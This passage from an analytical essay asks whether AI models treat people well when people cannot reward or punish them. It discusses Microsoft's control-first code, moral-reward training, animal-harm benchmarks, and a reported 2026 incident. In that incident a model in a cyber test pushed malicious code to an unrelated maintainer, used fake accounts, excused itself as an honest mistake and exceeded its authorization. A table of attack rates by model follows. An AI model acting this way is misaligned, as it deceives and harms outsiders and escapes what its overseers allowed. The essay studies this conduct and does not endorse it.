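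Microsoft published a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct for its own models in September 2026. According to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026), the draft ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. A model must accept shutdown and fail at a task rather than work around the rules. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training.

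Under Anthropic's approach, if the training worked, the model would treat people the same way even if they lost the power to enforce anything, because its values never depended on what people could do to it. But nobody could be sure of this beforehand, since a model that had only learned to sound decent would behave the same way until people lost that power.

The effect of Microsoft's approach depends on why the model follows the rule. A model that merely obeys whoever can shut it down will stop obeying when nobody can. If the model instead values human control for its own sake, it will try not to become independent, and would hand control back if it ended up in charge. In one respect this protects people better than good values would, since the dangerous situation might never arise. But people could lose control through no fault of that model, for instance if another AI took it from them,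 and a habit of accepting orders wouldn't determine how the model treats people who can no longer give them.

### Rewarding moral moves

Both documents describe what the developers hope for, but whether training can produce it is a separate question. Developers usually reward the answers that people prefer, but in *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents* (2024), Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi wrote moral principles directly into the reward. They had Gemma 2, a small Google model with two billion parameters, play the repeated prisoner's dilemma and trained it to make the moves that earned more reward.

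One reward penalized the model for defecting against a partner who had cooperated in the round before. Another gave it the total of both players' points. With the payoffs used earlier, that total is 6 if both players cooperate, 5 if only one does, and 2 if neither does. The model then earns more by cooperating whatever its partner does, so it no longer faces a dilemma.

The training worked in the prisoner's dilemma, and it could make a model unlearn a selfish strategy the researchers had taught it first. Some of the moral strategies carried over to several two-player games the model hadn't trained on.

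These two rewards treat a powerless partner very differently. The penalty for betraying a cooperator never applies when the partner can't cooperate, which is the same problem Barry raised about reciprocity. The total includes a partner's points whether or not the partner can do anything in return. But a model that maximized only the total would take 5 points from a helpless partner whenever it could turn them into 6 for itself, and a very capable AI might nearly always be able to make more out of resources than people could.

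The model kept following a norm in games where nobody rewarded it for doing so, which is mildly encouraging. But these were simple games of the same general kind, and the model was no longer learning, so selfish play could not be reinforced and displace the norm. Further training might well weaken it, as ordinary helpfulness training weakened compassion in the Llama model that Seawell, Brazilek and Tidmarsh studied.

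### Animals as a test case

Hume thought humans already held the same position over animals as the powerful masters in his thought experiment, so how models treat animals is some evidence of how they treat beings that can never repay them. *What do Large Language Models Say About Animals?* (Kanepajs, Basu and colleagues, 2025) introduces AnimalHarmBench, a test with 1,850 questions drawn from Reddit post titles and 2,500 that combine 50 kinds of animal with 50 situations. Language models grade each answer by whether it would make harm to animals more or less likely, and the scores are corrected for the models' tendency to favour their own answers. Scores differed significantly between leading models and also depended on the kind of animal.

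Jotautaitė, Caviola and colleagues (2025), in *Speciesism in AI*, gave models 1,003 items about discrimination on the basis of species. The models reliably recognized such discrimination but rarely condemned it. In free-form writing, they often made excuses for harming farmed animals but refused to do so for other animals. They seem to have learned the human norm against cruelty along with the exception most people make for pigs and chickens. An AI could keep such a norm permanently and still extend the exception to humans.

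More worryingly, Jotautaitė and colleagues also found that models asked whom to save showed no preference between a human and an animal with equal mental capacities, and tended to prefer an animal described as more capable than the human. They tentatively suggest that models may be weighing mental capacity rather than species. A being that ranked lives this way would have a principled reason to put itself ahead of humans once it was clearly more capable.

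A model may pass these tests for the same sort of reason that Kant's shopkeeper charged a child the fair price, which was to keep his other customers. A hen can't reward or punish a model, but the person who asked about the hen can be pleased or annoyed by the answer, and developers train models on such reactions. The tests also mostly measure what models say rather than what they do. And kindness to animals needn't extend to people, as with Mencius's king, who spared an ox while his subjects went hungry.

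### What Mythos 5 did in July 2026

Six months after Anthropic published the constitution, one of its models tried to deceive strangers on the internet. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, had asked several models to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, to measure how well they could break into computers. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the institute had deliberately left internet access on, and the usual safeguards against hacking were off.

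XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes the worst run. Claude Mythos 5 tried permitted methods first. When they failed, it submitted malicious code to a software project whose maintainer had nothing to do with the exercise, and used fake accounts to press for its approval. When another developer warned that the code was malicious, Mythos 5 passed the problem off as an honest mistake and tried again. Nobody approved the code, and UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports no real-world harm. Mythos 5 went beyond what AISI had authorized in nine of its 43 runs, and it accounted for 17 of the 19 such actions found among seven models.

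The fake accounts worked a little like Gyges' ring, because they hid Mythos 5's identity from the people it was deceiving. The concealment was incomplete, since the institute kept a record of everything. Even so, the conduct began on about 25 July, and UK AISI's *Incident Report* says the security team didn't notice unusual data transfers until the 28th.

Mythos 5 had described the maintainer as a simulated character. If it had good reason to think so, its conduct would be closer to bluffing at poker than to fraud. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested this by replaying the episode from just before the model submitted the code, with a simulator in place of the internet. The researchers edited the summary of earlier work that the model relied on, inserting up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person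 unconnected with the exercise.

After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked, that the attack was out of bounds and would harm a real person. But with all 16 additions, it continued attacking or preparing to attack in all 25 replays. Learning that the target was real did not change how often it attacked. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, that fell to three of 25 replays.

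An explicit prohibition restrained Mythos 5 far better than the knowledge that it would hurt somebody. This supports Microsoft's emphasis on control, at least for now. It is worrying for the longer term, because somebody has to issue a prohibition, and an AI beyond human control would have to be restrained by knowing that its actions would hurt somebody.

The gap between what Mythos 5 said and what it did resembles the one psychologists found between people's moral judgments and their actions. Of the other six models in the main comparison, all but Claude Opus 5.5 also often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that doing so would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that Mythos 5's moral training may have carried over well to answering direct questions but less well to long, difficult tasks. If so, asking a model about its values is a poor way to find out how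 it will act.

Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of plainly invalid argument that models gave when asked whether the maintainer was real, all of which favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was fake. Mythos 5, for instance, noticed that the project contained instructions for an AI coding assistant and inferred that an AI was running it, though many human programmers use such assistants. Depending on the model, only 11 to 57 per cent of attacks included explicit reasoning about harm. The people in Batson's coin experiments and the dictator-game players who chose ignorance excused themselves in similar ways.

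Järviniemi and colleagues call this motivated reasoning, and think the motive was probably to finish the assigned task. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) gives a similar diagnosis, and adds a willingness to do harm to complete a narrow task. This makes Mythos 5 unlike Gyges, who wanted a throne. The diagnosis relies on what models wrote while working, which may not reflect what caused their behaviour. The institute also had little information about how the models were trained.

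### Why models held back

The institute then tested eight models in 100 simulated scenarios of the same kind. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider and, when it didn't, the main reason given in its reasoning.

| Model | Attempted delivery | Main reason for holding back |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
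| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Harmful or out of bounds |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Harmful or out of bounds |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Harmful or out of bounds |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Harmful or out of bounds |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Harmful or out of bounds |

A model's reasons for not attacking matter more than its attack rate for predicting what a much more powerful model would do. Neither GPT-5.5 nor Opus 5.5 attacked, but GPT-5.5 mostly held back because it didn't expect an attack to work, and greater ability would remove that reason. Attack rates rose in OpenAI's later models, and from Opus 4.8 to the more capable Mythos 5. The stated reasons are only a rough guide, though. They were often mixed, and GPT-6 Astra attacked in about a third of its runs even though it usually cited harm or the limits of its task when it refrained.

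Claude models released after Mythos 5 attacked far less often. Models may act differently when they think they are being tested, so these low rates and GPT-6 Astra's high one may not reflect how the models act outside tests. XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic thinks better training may have contributed to the improvement, while the institute doesn't rule out that the newer models behaved better because they thought they were being tested.

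### What no test can yet arrange

All of these models depended on people. They run on chips and electricity that people supply, and their developers can retrain or withdraw them. People could still respond to what Mythos 5 did. For example, the institute stopped routinely allowing internet access in its hacking tests.

Researchers can imitate some of the three ways of not needing others, but only on a small scale. They can give a model a partner who is useless to it and can't retaliate, or lead it to expect that nobody will find out what it does. But they can't make humanity as a whole useless to the model and unable to harm it. The same difficulty arose with the merchant who adopted honesty as a lifelong policy.

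If researchers told a model that it no longer needs anyone, its good behaviour would be weak evidence of an internalized norm. The model might treat the claim as fiction, and its answer would then show how it writes stories about powerful AIs. If it took the claim seriously, it would have reason to check whether it was true, and a slight doubt would be enough to keep a model that acts only out of self-interest behaving well.

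Bad behaviour is more informative. Mythos 5 mistreated a stranger while its developer could still retrain it, so a model's dependence on people in general doesn't protect each person it deals with. However, it was working on a task people gave it, and an AI that no longer worked for anyone might have different or fewer reasons to harm people. It would also be a different model with different training. In a separate assessment of other incidents, Anthropic acknowledged that it is hard to build tests that predict what even current models will do in the real world.

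Researchers could run a more modest experiment that varies how useful people are to a model and how much power they have over it, while keeping everything else the same, to see whether the model treats them differently. If it treated people steadily worse as they had less to offer, that would be a clear warning. Equal treatment would be reassuring, but only about the levels of dependence that researchers can create while they can still switch the model off.
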